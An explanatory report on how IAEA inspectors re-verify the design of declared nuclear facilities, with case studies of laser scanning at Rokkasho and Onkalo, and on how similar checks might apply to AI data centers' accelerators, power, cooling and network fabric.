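# Detecting Undeclared Changes to Declared Facilities: Nuclear Design Re-verification and AI Data Centers

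## What design re-verification is, and what a data center consists of

Design re-verification is a recurring check that a nuclear plant still matches the description its government has given of it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do this from the first excavation until the last equipment is removed. They walk through the building with drawings, photographs and measurements from earlier visits and look for differences, such as a new pipe, a larger tank, or a door where the drawings show a wall. The check is part of the IAEA's safeguards, the system of accounts and inspections it uses to verify that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. Under Article III.1 of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, every party without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

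Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would send inspectors into large data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train AI systems. Like nuclear inspectors, they would face the problem that an owner can change a facility after they have verified it.

### How a declared plant can be misused

Much of the IAEA's work is checking accounts of nuclear material. A plant operator records the uranium and plutonium on site, and inspectors compare those records with the stock in a physical inventory verification. The records cover only material that the operator has declared, so inspectors can learn little from them about what the plant's equipment could do with material from elsewhere. Changes to the equipment can greatly alter those capabilities.

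An enrichment plant is the clearest example. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, an isotope that fissions readily. A centrifuge raises that share slightly and pipes the uranium gas to the next centrifuge, and a group of centrifuges connected this way is called a cascade. Most power reactors need fuel with no more than about 5 percent uranium-235. If the operator re-pipes the cascades so that the gas passes through more stages, the same centrifuges produce less uranium but enrich it much further. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) sets the boundary between low and high enriched uranium at 20 percent. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming the state had already built and tested everything else. The estimate is three to twelve months for low enriched uranium, one to three weeks for high enriched uranium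 oxide, and seven to ten days for high enriched metal. Re-piping could therefore shorten other states' warning by months.

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. An extra tank or pipe there could treat undeclared fuel, and a new hole in a wall could let someone remove plutonium without passing the cameras. The IAEA glossary describes one possible route to a weapon, in which a state diverts used fuel from its declared stock, reprocesses it secretly at a declared plant, and turns the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. An undeclared modification, meaning a change the state was required to report but did not, could make the secret reprocessing possible.

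### What the state declares, and what inspectors do with it

Design information is the declared description of a facility's layout, equipment, capacity and flows, so far as these matter for inspection. The state submits it on a form, the design information questionnaire (DIQ), of which the IAEA keeps a version for each type of facility. Durst, Metcalf and colleagues (2009), in *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification*, sort its contents under four heads:

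- the plant's general character, purpose, capacity and location;
- its layout, with the form, position and flow of the nuclear material;
- the features that bear on accounting, containment and surveillance;
- the operator's procedures for controlling material.

The workshop, held at Idaho National Laboratory, brought together specialists from American government laboratories, many of whom were former IAEA inspectors or had helped with such checks. Of the public sources used here, their report describes the procedure most fully, but it covers the practice of 2009, and the IAEA has since changed how it plans its visits.

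IAEA staff first examine the questionnaire for gaps and contradictions and compare it with engineering drawings, photographs, technical reports and marketing brochures. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014) gives the main purpose of this examination as working out a safeguards approach for the particular plant, which covers where to measure material, where to mount cameras and fix seals, and which equipment to watch. Staff start long before builders pour concrete, since finished walls and floors will hide much of what the inspectors need to see.

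Design information verification (DIV) is the on-site check that the declared description is correct and complete. During the initial DIV, early in construction, inspectors may photograph the forms for the concrete before it is poured. Later they walk through the building with detailed plans, confirm what was built and look for features missing from the drawings. They measure rooms with tapes and laser distance meters, or record them with a 3D laser scanner, as at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. They read instruments in the control room and take swipe samples for traces of nuclear material. They use the volume of vessels and the size of pipe connections to judge whether the plant's real capacity matches the declared one. They also look for spare room, because a basement, a mezzanine or a pipe trench could hold an undeclared extension of the process.

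In one of the cruder methods that Durst and colleagues describe, inspectors compare a building's footprint with those of similar plants to gauge its size and capacity. The workshop's participants regarded the result as a rough estimate, useful only alongside other observations. It is easy to picture inspectors using this method at a data center.

The IAEA does this work under a written DIV plan for each facility, which lists the checks for each stage of the facility's life. In 2009 the agency's internal manual divided that life into eight phases, from pre-construction to "decommissioned for safeguards purposes", and gave codes to sixteen kinds of activity. Most of these activities concern nuclear material, process equipment or records. One covers the utilities and support systems that serve the process, so these systems already fall within the inspectors' remit.

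The examination also produces the essential equipment list, the IAEA's list of the items that determine a facility's function, capacity or status. Under the IAEA guide, staff decide whether to include an item by asking whether the main process depends on it, whether it is on the open market and easy to obtain, and whether it is complex to modify, reinstall or repair. They also ask whether inspectors could easily detect such work, how much the item matters for safeguards, and whether it was specially designed for nuclear use. The guide gives no weights for these tests. Items that play no direct part in the process can also qualify, such as the racks and casks through which the fuel passes.

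The list's primary purpose is to determine when a facility is decommissioned, which the IAEA accepts only once every item on the list is gone or inoperable and no nuclear material remains. While a plant is operating, the state must also tell the IAEA before changing any listed equipment. This requirement depends on the list being current, and in 2009 Durst and colleagues were concerned enough to recommend that the IAEA update its lists across the facilities under safeguards.

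### The duty to report changes

The legal basis for design re-verification is INFCIRC/153, a 1972 IAEA model text. States without nuclear weapons sign comprehensive safeguards agreements based on it. Paragraph 48 provides that the IAEA "may send inspectors to facilities to verify the design information". Under a separate clause, the agency re-examines that information when operating conditions change, when safeguards technology develops, or when experience with verification gives it cause. The IAEA keeps the right to verify design information until it has confirmed that the facility is decommissioned. The right also gives inspectors wider access than a routine inspection, in which they may enter only the strategic points that the state and the IAEA have agreed in advance.

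The state must keep the description accurate. According to the IAEA glossary, a state submits an updated DIQ whenever it plans a modification "relevant for safeguards purposes" or makes a significant change to the design or to operating practices. The Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed procedures that each state negotiates with the IAEA, set the time limits. The state and its operator first decide which changes are relevant, and trivial ones, such as a new light fitting, go unreported. The essential equipment list narrows their discretion by naming items in advance.

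States once had to supply design information for a new plant as early as possible before nuclear material entered it, so the IAEA could still learn of a plant when it was already well on its way to completion. Iraq's case led to a stricter rule. Iraq was a party to the non-proliferation treaty, and the IAEA had been inspecting there. Thome (1992), a former member of the IAEA team that went into Iraq after the Gulf War, wrote that beforehand people knew only the results of the agency's twice-yearly visits. According to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), the Board of Governors, the agency's governing body of member states, considered Iraq's case on 12 September 1991. The sixth inspection mission began eleven days later, and its members found documents in two offices in central Baghdad. An IAEA report to the agency's General Conference described these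 documents as conclusive evidence of a major programme to design and develop nuclear weapons, closely tied to Iraq's work on enriched uranium.

In 1992 the Board called on all states with comprehensive agreements to send preliminary design information as soon as they decided to build a facility, authorize its construction, or modify an existing one. This became an obligation for states as they accepted it into their Subsidiary Arrangements, where it is called modified Code 3.1. Iran agreed to the text in February 2003 but later did not implement it (IAEA, *Statement by the Legal Adviser*, 2009).

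Early notice solved only part of the problem that Iraq had exposed. In the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), the agency's Director General attributed the update of the system to a growing need for assurance that states had no undeclared nuclear activities. According to the IAEA glossary, discoveries at undeclared locations led to the reforms of the 1990s. Re-verification cannot find a secret plant, because it only checks whether a declared one still matches what the state reported.

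### How often inspectors return

According to Durst and colleagues, in 2009 inspectors re-verified a facility's design at least once a year, typically during the physical inventory verification. In 2014 the IAEA guide still described DIVs as typically annual and often combined with a routine inspection. This yearly frequency is a matter of practice, and the way the IAEA sets it has changed. The Safeguards Criteria, which the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995, fixed the frequency and intensity of checks for each type of facility, whatever the state. The IAEA has since shifted to approaches tailored to individual states, with an annual plan that schedules the visits. Where a state has no such approach, the IAEA relies mainly on the Criteria. The approaches and plans are internal documents, so outsiders cannot look up how often a particular plant gets a DIV today, and "about once a year"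 is the best general figure.

Under 2009 practice, three things could trigger a further re-verification: the facility entering a new phase of its life, a modification that changed its nominal capacity, or a provision in the Subsidiary Arrangements. The 2014 guide also provides for additional DIVs whenever a state revises its design information to reflect planned changes. These DIVs can take place before, during or after the work.

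A case in the IAEA guide, the enlargement of a store for spent reactor fuel, shows how much trouble a modification can cause even when the state announces it and the operator helps to inspect it. The national authority sent in the plans beforehand and updated the DIQ with drawings, a timeline and the new capacity. IAEA staff asked how their cameras and seals would keep working during construction, and how they could be sure that the builders opened no new route out of the old building. They were worried about continuity of knowledge, the unbroken assurance from seals, cameras or inspectors' presence that something already verified has not changed since. A temporary wall was put up to protect that continuity, but a crane parked nearby blocked a camera's view. Inspectors had to fall back on comparing the dimensions of the store with the design information to confirm that the access routes were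 still the same. When the work was over, they checked the new walls for openings and fitted a camera with a wider lens.

Ordinary periodic visits are less thorough. The IAEA manual, as quoted by Durst and colleagues, describes a periodic DIV as "not a complete verification", and planners choose a limited number of objectives from the DIV plan. One visit may concentrate on process equipment, the next on the general layout, and another on the accounting system. If a change is in a part of the building that one year's objectives don't cover, the agency could take until a later visit to compare it with the record. Workload explains some of this. At the end of 2007 the IAEA had 949 nuclear facilities and other locations under safeguards or containing safeguarded material, of which 197 were power plants and only 8 were reprocessing plants. The agency also announces a planned DIV to the state and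 describes its scope, though it cannot always name the exact rooms in advance.

### The parts of a data center

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses large numbers of computers and keeps them powered, cool and connected. The computers stand in data halls, which are wide rooms filled with rows of tall cabinets. Each cabinet, called a rack, has its own power, cooling and network connections, and servers slide into it one above another. A server is a complete computer with processors, memory and network ports. Servers for AI training also contain accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that perform the calculations training needs at very high speed. A common arrangement is eight accelerators per server and several servers per rack. Some newer designs pack dozens of accelerators into one rack and connect them so closely that the rack works much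 like a single machine.

Electricity reaches the racks in stages. A high-voltage line connects the grid to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear (large circuit breakers and the bars that connect them) divides the supply among the buildings, and more transformers lower the voltage further. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that carries the load for the short time backup generators need to start. Cables or overhead bars bring the current along the rows, and power supplies in the racks convert it for the chips. The stage with the lowest rating on the path limits how much power the hall can draw.

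Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. In an air-cooled hall, fans push cold air into the aisle in front of the racks and draw hot air from the aisle behind. Dense racks of accelerators give off more heat than air can easily remove, so many halls pipe liquid to metal plates on the chips. Pumps carry the warmed liquid to heat exchangers, and chillers, cooling towers or large banks of fans release the heat outdoors. If the cooling falls short, the chips slow down or shut off, so cooling capacity, like the power supply, limits how much computing a hall can do.

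The remaining part is the network fabric, the switches and cables that join accelerators so that they can work on one training run. Short, very fast links connect the accelerators inside a server or rack. Longer cables, many of them optical fibre, run from the servers to switches, and further layers of switches connect the rows of the hall. A separate, slower network usually handles storage and administration, so a cable leaving a rack is not necessarily a training connection.

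### What sets training capacity

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters, while the system works through an enormous body of examples. A large model needs far more calculation than one accelerator could deliver in a reasonable time, so thousands of them share the job. A simple product gives the amount of calculation that a run can use:

*C = N × r × u × t*

*N* is the number of accelerators, *r* the peak rate of each in operations per second, *u* the fraction of that peak which goes into useful work, and *t* the length of the run in seconds. Take 10,000 accelerators that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak, and let them run for 90 days, about 7.8 million seconds, at a useful fraction of 0.35. The total is about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. (The figures are round numbers for illustration.)

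Doubling the number of accelerators doubles the total, if *u* does not fall, and requires more racks, power and cooling. Replacing every accelerator with a model three times as fast triples the total, while the number of accelerators stays at 10,000. A declaration of the number of accelerators is therefore a poor guide to capacity unless it also gives their type. Power is a poor measure of capacity for the same reason. If a hall can draw 20 megawatts and each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the hall can run at most 10,000 of them. If a later generation does three times the calculation on the same 2 kilowatts, the limit is still 10,000, but the hall can do three times as much training.

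The fabric affects *u* because accelerators do no useful work while they wait for data from one another. In the simplest form of shared training, each accelerator processes its own batch of examples, and then all of them combine their results before starting the next step. Very large models also exceed the memory of a single accelerator, so different chips hold different parts and exchange intermediate results within a step. If the calculation in each step takes 1 second and the exchange then takes 0.1 seconds, the accelerators are busy for 1/1.1, or about 91 percent, of the time. On a fabric ten times slower, the exchange takes a full second and the share falls to 50 percent. Real systems overlap calculation and exchange and lose time in other ways, but a slower fabric still reduces the share, and the loss grows as more accelerators join a run.

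Two halls with 5,000 accelerators each and only a low-bandwidth connection between them can train two models side by side, or one model slowly. With enough fibre and switches between them, they can train one model on all 10,000 accelerators. This is fairly similar to an enrichment plant, where new connections among the same machines also change what the site can make.

The tests for the IAEA's essential equipment list are awkward to apply to a data center. Accelerators matter most to its function, but they are commercial products in racks that technicians can open and refill, and servers look much alike from the aisle. Substations, large transformers and cooling plant are bulky, slow to obtain, hard to replace and easy to see, but they set only an upper limit on training capacity. In a reprocessing plant, the items that matter most tend to be large vessels and pipes behind thick concrete,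 which an operator could hardly replace between annual visits.

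## Rokkasho: recording a reprocessing plant before it is sealed

The chemistry in a reprocessing plant takes place in process cells, thick-walled concrete rooms full of tanks and pipes. Once spent fuel has passed through a cell, the radiation is usually too strong for anyone to enter, so inspectors have to finish recording the cell before then. The IAEA's biggest attempt to do this was at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant, which Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) built in northern Japan.

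JNFL designed Rokkasho to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. A much smaller German plant at Karlsruhe recovered around 300 kilograms of plutonium a year from around 30 tonnes of fuel, or about 1 percent. At the same ratio, Rokkasho would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms, a thousandth of that, as roughly enough for one bomb. According to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), everyone involved recognised that measurements alone would be too insensitive to reveal the loss of that amount or misuse of the plant. The IAEA needed other evidence that JNFL was running the plant as declared, so it was very important for inspectors to know which tanks and pipes were there.

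### Drawings, tape measures and Polaroids

The IAEA had already seen the effects of getting involved late at Tokai, an older and smaller Japanese plant. It had little or no say in that plant's design, and from 1987 it spent about ten years on a plan to improve safeguards there. Ehinger and Johnson draw a rule from Tokai, which Rokkasho met only in part, that after inspectors first check a design feature, they must either preserve continuity of knowledge about it or be able to check it again throughout the plant's life.

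JNFL and the IAEA began talking in the late 1980s, and inspectors began reviewing the drawings in the mid-1990s at JNFL's business office in Tokyo. JNFL kept the drawings, process schematics and flow sheets on a computer inside a protective enclosure. The Japanese authorities and the IAEA both put seals on it, so neither could open it without the other finding out. Besides the usual checks for consistency, inspectors looked for routes someone could use to remove nuclear material.

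Seeing the drawings early gave the IAEA less influence than one might expect, because JNFL's contracts made design changes very difficult and the IAEA could not yet say exactly what it needed. One example is the tank that measures the dissolved fuel at the start of the process. The Japanese side had built an exact copy at a demonstration facility to learn how it behaved, but during commissioning at Rokkasho, air collected under sheaths around the tubes that gauge the liquid's depth and made the pressure readings wrong. JNFL had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. Inspectors could not have found this fault by comparing the tank with its drawings, because the sheaths were part of the design.

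In 1996 the inspections moved north to the building site. Some of the process buildings have as many as four basement levels, and inspectors checked the depth of the excavations before the builders poured the concrete. They visited about every three months at first, then monthly once the builders began to install pipes and vessels. JNFL set up a team to coordinate with the inspectors and paid for one of its own staff to work at IAEA headquarters in Vienna, largely so that inspectors would know when each area was ready for them.

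Until 2002 the inspectors used tape measures, rulers, laser distance meters, sketch pads and Polaroid cameras. Durst and colleagues judged these tools reasonably effective in the early stages, when inspectors were mainly interested in walls, openings and routes through the building. They are much less suitable for a room packed with pipes. An inspector who returns with an old photograph has to spot any changes by eye, and nobody checks for missed ones.

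Idaho National Laboratory wrote software to help with this. Inspectors would digitise the old photograph and take a new one, and the program would mark the areas that differ. The laboratory tested it on a photograph of a centrifuge hall from an enrichment company's brochure and a copy that staff had altered slightly. The program found changes that were nearly invisible to the naked eye, but the test was easy because the copy had the same viewpoint and lighting as the original. With two photographs taken separately, inspectors would have to loosen the tolerance to avoid false alarms from shadows and contrast, and the program would presumably miss some small changes. In 2009 the IAEA was not yet using such software on its Polaroids.

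### Choosing what to check

Inspectors could not verify every relevant feature of a plant this size. According to Ehinger and Johnson, they checked some kinds of feature completely and others only at a low random level, depending on their importance for safeguards.

The vessels are the best-documented case. JNFL's control system would monitor hundreds of them, and JNFL had to calibrate each one, which means adding known amounts of liquid and recording the instrument readings so that staff can later turn a reading into a volume. A false calibration could hide plutonium every time the vessel was used. The IAEA reviewed the design information and concluded that a little under 100 vessels were relevant to safeguards. Inspectors then divided their effort among these:

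- for the less important vessels, the IAEA took JNFL's data and worked out its own calibration equations;
- for more important ones, inspectors watched at least one calibration run and recorded the data independently;
- for the most important, they fully inspected three runs.

Even for this reduced set, the work was slow and took a lot of staff. It is also hard to repeat, because technicians often set up the calibration equipment inside the cell and added liquid directly to the tank. After the cell closes, they have to add it from outside, through pipes they may not have used the first time. If a later calibration gives a different result, inspectors would have to rule out the change of method as the cause before suspecting that the tank had changed.

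Random sampling gives only a modest chance of finding a single change. If inspectors check a fraction *f* of the features, picked at random, and the operator has altered *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

*P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*

The IAEA has not published the sampling rates, but if inspectors checked a random 5 percent of features, they would have a 5 percent chance of finding a single altered feature and a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of ten. Sampling is therefore more likely to detect a large modification with many parts than one extra pipe, which is a good reason to trace the critical pipes completely. Sampling also works better if the operator cannot predict which features will be checked. In its 2019 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants*, the IAEA tells designers to expect random sampling of the less important features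 and a different selection of checks at each visit.

A cell could also change after inspectors had checked it, because construction went on around the clock. Inspectors therefore returned to randomly chosen cells just before JNFL permanently closed them and verified the designs again. They also traced and documented the critical pipe runs. Ehinger and Johnson concede that, despite great efforts, inspectors did not always preserve continuity of knowledge. In a later paper on the plant, *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, Johnson and Ehinger (2010) call preserving it the biggest challenge of the verification work.

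According to the 2019 guide, IAEA inspectors now examine a cell before it closes and put seals on the entrances. If engineers need to get back in, an inspector can watch the work and renew the seals. At later visits inspectors look for new openings in the walls, since an added pipe that carries material out of a closed cell has to pass through a wall. This check would not reveal a new connection between two tanks inside the same cell. For that the IAEA has to rely on instruments that follow the liquid. Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. They mainly track nuclear material, but the guide also lists detecting design changes as a use for process monitoring.

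### What the laser scanner added

The IAEA office in charge of the Rokkasho project asked the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, for a faster way to record the cells. The result was the 3D laser range finder (3DLR), which inspectors used at Rokkasho from 2002. It combines a commercial Zoller and Fröhlich surveying scanner with the centre's software.

The scanner sends an infrared laser beam in every direction around the room and uses the reflection to measure the distance to each surface. Each direction and distance gives one point, and a laptop assembles the points into a three-dimensional image, usually in less than five minutes. The image gives dimensions to about 1 millimetre. The scanner's range was 50 metres at first and later 80, and inspectors could cover longer spaces by moving it and scanning again.

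The inspectors' work in the cells was now mostly scanning. They did the checking at a workstation in their office at the plant, measuring pipes and vessels on the screen and comparing them with the engineering drawings. At a later visit they could scan the room again, and the software would highlight anything that had moved by more than a set tolerance, which Durst and colleagues give as 1 centimetre or less. (The Onkalo case, in the next section, shows how this comparison works.) In *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, Jung, Lebrun and colleagues at the IAEA and the Joint Research Centre point out that the second scan can be taken from a different position, and even with a different model of scanner.

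Inspectors compare later scans against a verified 3D record called the reference model. Making this model was harder than running the scanner. The beam stops at the first solid object, so inspectors had to scan a crowded cell from several corners. The builders' scaffolding and tarpaulins were often still up and blocked the view. Merging the scans into one model took considerable time, and the images were very difficult to interpret if the inspector had not noted exactly where the scanner stood. But even an incomplete scan recorded more than anyone could have drawn by hand.

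The software compared one scan with another automatically, but inspectors themselves had to compare the first scan with the drawings. Many of them had trained as nuclear physicists or instrument specialists and could not read the full range of engineering drawings. I think this matters more than the scanner's accuracy, because a mistake at this stage goes into the reference model, and later scans would match that model without triggering a warning.

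The scanner also records only the surfaces its beam can reach. Inspectors still checked the insides of vessels by eye, with cameras and sketch pads. Pipes inside concrete or under the floor did not show up in the scans.

Inspectors also could not take the scanner into a cell that had become highly radioactive. A scan from before closure is still useful as a baseline, but inspectors need a second scan to compare with it. In 2010 Johnson and Ehinger still listed a scanner that could re-enter contaminated areas as an unmet need. The workshop considered robots, which could map a closed area to within about 2 centimetres, but some plant operators feared that a robot would snag and damage cabling. The 2019 guide shows a 3DLR scanning through the window of an enclosure, which avoids the contamination but captures only what is visible from that window.

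In 2009 Durst and colleagues reported that the IAEA had only three of these scanners. All were the 2003 model, which was heavy, needed a 16-kilogram battery and had trouble starting up. One stayed permanently at Rokkasho, and inspectors did not even take it to the plutonium site at Tokai. The workshop estimated that about 40 of some 250 inspectors had trained on the scanner and that perhaps 10 of those had since left. The developers had released an improved model in 2008, but the IAEA did not own one. The workshop recommended that the United States pay about $50,000 each to upgrade the three old units and about $200,000 each for three new ones.

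Six years later, Hall and Duchene (2015) wrote in *New Tools for Facility Change Detection through 3D-Sensing for IAEA Safeguards* that inspectors still used the scanner only in limited circumstances because it was cumbersome and expensive. They looked to off-the-shelf sensors as an alternative. The 2019 guide still includes the 3DLR, so the IAEA has not dropped the method. Since 2014, inspectors at Onkalo, a Finnish repository for spent fuel, have used newer scanners, some of which record while moving.

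### Looking for hidden pipes

An operator adding secret processing capacity would probably hide the pipes, so the IAEA and several laboratories have tried instruments that do not rely on visible surfaces.

Gamma imaging detects the radiation from nuclear material inside a pipe. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories built a camera that uses Compton scattering, in which a gamma ray hits an electron, loses some energy and changes direction. The angle *θ* of the turn follows from the energy before the collision, *E₁*, and after it, *E₂*, in thousands of electronvolts:

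*cos θ = 1 − 511 × (1/E₂ − 1/E₁)*

Each gamma ray therefore places the source somewhere on a cone, and the source is where many cones cross. The researchers mounted the camera on a 3DLR to show the radiation on a 3D map of the room. They hid a one-metre rod of radioactive europium in a laboratory as a stand-in for an undeclared pipe, and the system found it. The measurement took between 30 minutes and several hours, compared with a few minutes for a laser scan. The laboratory was also open, whereas a working plant has declared pipes full of radioactive liquid on every side, and the camera would not detect an empty pipe.

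Ground-penetrating radar works on empty pipes too. It sends short radio pulses into the ground or a wall and records the echoes from places where the electrical properties change. Depth is half the echo's delay multiplied by the pulse's speed. For a concrete beam, Jung and colleagues used a speed of 0.12 metres per nanosecond, so an echo after 10 nanoseconds comes from 0.6 metres down. They say the pulses can reach up to 15 metres in dry sand, granite or concrete, but sometimes less than 1 metre in wet clay. Lower frequencies go deeper but show less detail. Their examples include the steel inside that beam and a metal box under a floor.

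In the field, however, the IAEA's own radar was heavy, needed a trained technician, and gave flat images in which buried objects were often hard to make out, according to Durst and colleagues. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and its partners wrote software that turned the echoes into three-dimensional images, and used it to locate waste drums and vessels at Hanford, an American nuclear site whose desert soil suits radar. The workshop thought the system would need more work before it could find pipes in concrete. The steel reinforcement in a plant's walls also reflects the pulses, which probably makes the search harder.

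An infrared camera senses differences in surface temperature. The IAEA's camera can distinguish 0.1 degrees, and Jung and colleagues report that such images can reveal warm or cold pipework even behind a wall. In one of their images, taken at the end of a sunny afternoon, a building's slabs and walls stand out because they warmed at different rates. The camera cannot reveal a pipe that is at the same temperature as its surroundings.

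X-ray fluorescence helps inspectors identify a pipe they have already found. A portable device shines X-rays on the metal, whose atoms emit X-rays at energies characteristic of each element, and within seconds the inspector knows which alloy it is. The method measures only the surface. Jung and colleagues tested it on a brass reference sample containing 59 percent copper and 40 percent zinc, and measured 63.7 and 37.45 percent, which is accurate enough to recognise brass. The iron measurement was useless, at 0.26 percent for a sample that contained 0.0004 percent.

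The Joint Research Centre also adapted its scanner for use on a vehicle, to map whole sites from outside. It can detect pipes between buildings and dips in the soil over buried pipes, so inspectors would know where to use the radar. The centre demonstrated it on the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, but by 2009 the agency had not bought one.

Tools for finding concealed equipment lagged well behind the scanner. Jung and colleagues describe radar, infrared and X-ray fluorescence as authorised for safeguards, while the gamma camera was still a laboratory prototype when the workshop met. The workshop concluded that the need to find concealed equipment was largely unmet. In 2019 the IAEA's guide listed radar, acoustic tools and endoscopes, which inspectors can use to look for branches in pipes they cannot otherwise reach.

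### Why the scans stayed at the plant

The scans were almost as detailed as photographs. They showed JNFL's proprietary designs and how to build a reprocessing plant, knowledge that the non-proliferation system is meant to contain. Inspectors already kept the paper drawings at Rokkasho in locked cabinets under joint seal. The Japanese authorities and JNFL did not let inspectors take hard disks of scans to Vienna, so the inspectors did all the analysis in their office at the plant.

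This made the work slower, because colleagues at headquarters could not help with the merging or recheck doubtful results. Durst and colleagues suspected that worries about data security might be the underlying reason the IAEA did not use its scanners more widely. Where a feature was too sensitive to record, inspectors could often verify it indirectly, by watching tests or checking the equipment around it. Owners of AI data centers would also have secrets to protect, so proposals for inspecting them have to deal with the same conflict between inspection and secrecy.

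### The plant since then

In 2006 JNFL was testing the plant with real spent fuel and planned to begin commercial operation the following year. It has postponed the date many times since, and in August 2024 it moved completion to the fiscal year that ends in March 2027. The tests contaminated some of the plant's cells, so the inspectors' record of those cells dates from before the tests, even though the plant has not yet entered regular service.

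The scanner that stayed at Rokkasho was for periodic re-verification, and inspectors can use it in any area people can still enter. Neither of the two later accounts by Ehinger and Johnson mentions a repeat scan of a contaminated cell.

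## Onkalo: how a new scan is compared with an old one

Onkalo is a repository for spent reactor fuel on the Finnish island of Olkiluoto. Inspectors can go back into its tunnels with a scanner, which they cannot do in Rokkasho's contaminated cells. Inspectors from the IAEA and from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, have recorded the tunnels in 3D since 2014. The Joint Research Centre, which built the Rokkasho scanner, developed a mobile system for this work and has published a good deal about how its software compares a new scan with an old one.

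Posiva, a waste management company owned by two energy producers, has been developing the Onkalo spent fuel repository for decades. According to Nuclear News' *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026), Finland's nuclear regulator gave the repository a favourable safety assessment, and in August 2026 Posiva was waiting for its operating licence. Euronews (2018) described a network of tunnels several kilometres long, 450 metres down in the granite. Posiva plans to lower canisters of fuel into holes in the tunnel floors and then fill the tunnels with clay. After that, nobody can count the fuel without digging it out, so inspectors need to be confident that no undeclared tunnel or chamber gives access to it. Such a tunnel would be metres wide, which makes it much easier to find than an extra pipe in a process cell.

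### Building the reference model

*A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors at Onkalo verify each new stretch of tunnel after excavation with a slow, high-precision static scanner and add it to a 3D model. For re-verification, they return with a faster, less accurate mobile scanner and compare its data with the model.

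An inspector using a static scanner has to set up its tripod again at each new position. The extra time is worthwhile for the reference model, which Jung and colleagues advise inspectors to record under the best possible conditions, with fine resolution, low noise and several viewpoints.

Software joins the scans by matching the surfaces that neighbouring scans share. In a long tunnel, the small errors in the joins add up. If each join is off by a random 2 millimetres, a chain of 100 joins will typically be off by about 2 × √100 = 20 millimetres at the far end. Surveyors can prevent this by measuring the position of some scans independently. They can then lock those scans in place in the Joint Research Centre's software, which fits the other scans around them, as *Sensor Tracking and Mapping (STeAM)* (Sanchez Belenguer, Taddei and colleagues, 2018) explains.

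Inspectors also have to check the model against the declared design before they rely on it. At Rokkasho they did this on screen, one measurement at a time. The newer software can convert a computer-aided design model into a point cloud, use it as the reference, and automatically mark differences between the plan and the building. Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues suggest this for following progress on construction sites. In a tunnel blasted out of rock the comparison would be rough, because the rock never breaks exactly along the planned profile, but it should still reveal an extra side tunnel.

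### Scanning on foot

For re-verification, an inspector carries the mobile scanner on a backpack. In the 2018 version, a laser sensor takes 12 scans a second, a motion sensor helps the software track the inspector's movements, and a panoramic camera records colour images. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second moves only 10 centimetres between scans, so the system records each surface many times from slightly different positions. A tablet shows the results on the spot.

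The main gain is speed. In 2015, Erik Wolfart of the Joint Research Centre told LIDAR Magazine that an inspection that had taken eight people a week with fixed scanners should take two people one day, or 2 person-days instead of 40, assuming a five-day week. The first inspection with the backpack was not due until the following month, and the article's author was sales director at the company that makes the laser sensor, so the figure was a forecast from people with an interest in the system. Even half that saving would make re-scanning several kilometres of tunnel much more practical.

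The backpack is faster because its sensor takes ten or more quick scans a second, but these are less accurate and have lower resolution. The centre's team won a Microsoft-sponsored indoor positioning competition with it, locating the wearer with an error of 0.2 metres. That is accurate enough for inspectors to also use the system to attach a photograph or a radiation reading to the right place in a facility. The figure does not measure how finely the software can compare two walls, because that comparison uses thousands of points at once.

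### Lining up the two records

The scanner measures every point relative to itself. Before the software can compare two scans, it has to work out where in the tunnel the scanner was and which way it was facing. Satellite positioning does not work underground, so the software infers both from the shape of the surroundings.

*Method and device for real-time mapping and localization* (Sequeira, Wolfart and colleagues, 2019), the American patent on the system, describes how it first finds a rough location. The software divides the all-round view into a grid and takes the median distance in each box, which reduces the view to a short list of numbers. It then searches for similar lists among those it has prepared for positions in the reference model, and can limit the search to places where a person could stand. Several places may fit, since one stretch of tunnel looks much like another. The software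 weights each candidate by how well it matches, and checks again as the inspector walks on, until the candidates converge on one location.

A method called iterative closest point then makes the alignment precise. The software pairs every new point with the nearest place in the reference and calculates the rotation and shift that bring the pairs closest together. After moving the new scan accordingly, it pairs the points again, because some of them now have a different nearest neighbour. It repeats this until the result hardly changes. In a common version of the method, the quantity it minimises is

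*E = Σ [nᵢ · (R pᵢ + t − qᵢ)]²*

where *pᵢ* is a new point, *qᵢ* its partner in the reference, *nᵢ* the direction perpendicular to the surface at *qᵢ*, and *R* and *t* the rotation and shift. Because of *nᵢ*, only the distance towards or away from the surface counts, and a point can slide along a wall without adding to the total.

This is a problem in a tunnel because, if the walls were perfectly smooth, the whole scan could slide lengthwise without changing *E*, and the software could not tell how far along the inspector was. Rough rock, junctions and equipment on the walls help the software work out the lengthwise position. A lengthwise error hardly affects the measured distance to the walls, but it can make a door or a cable bracket appear to have moved.

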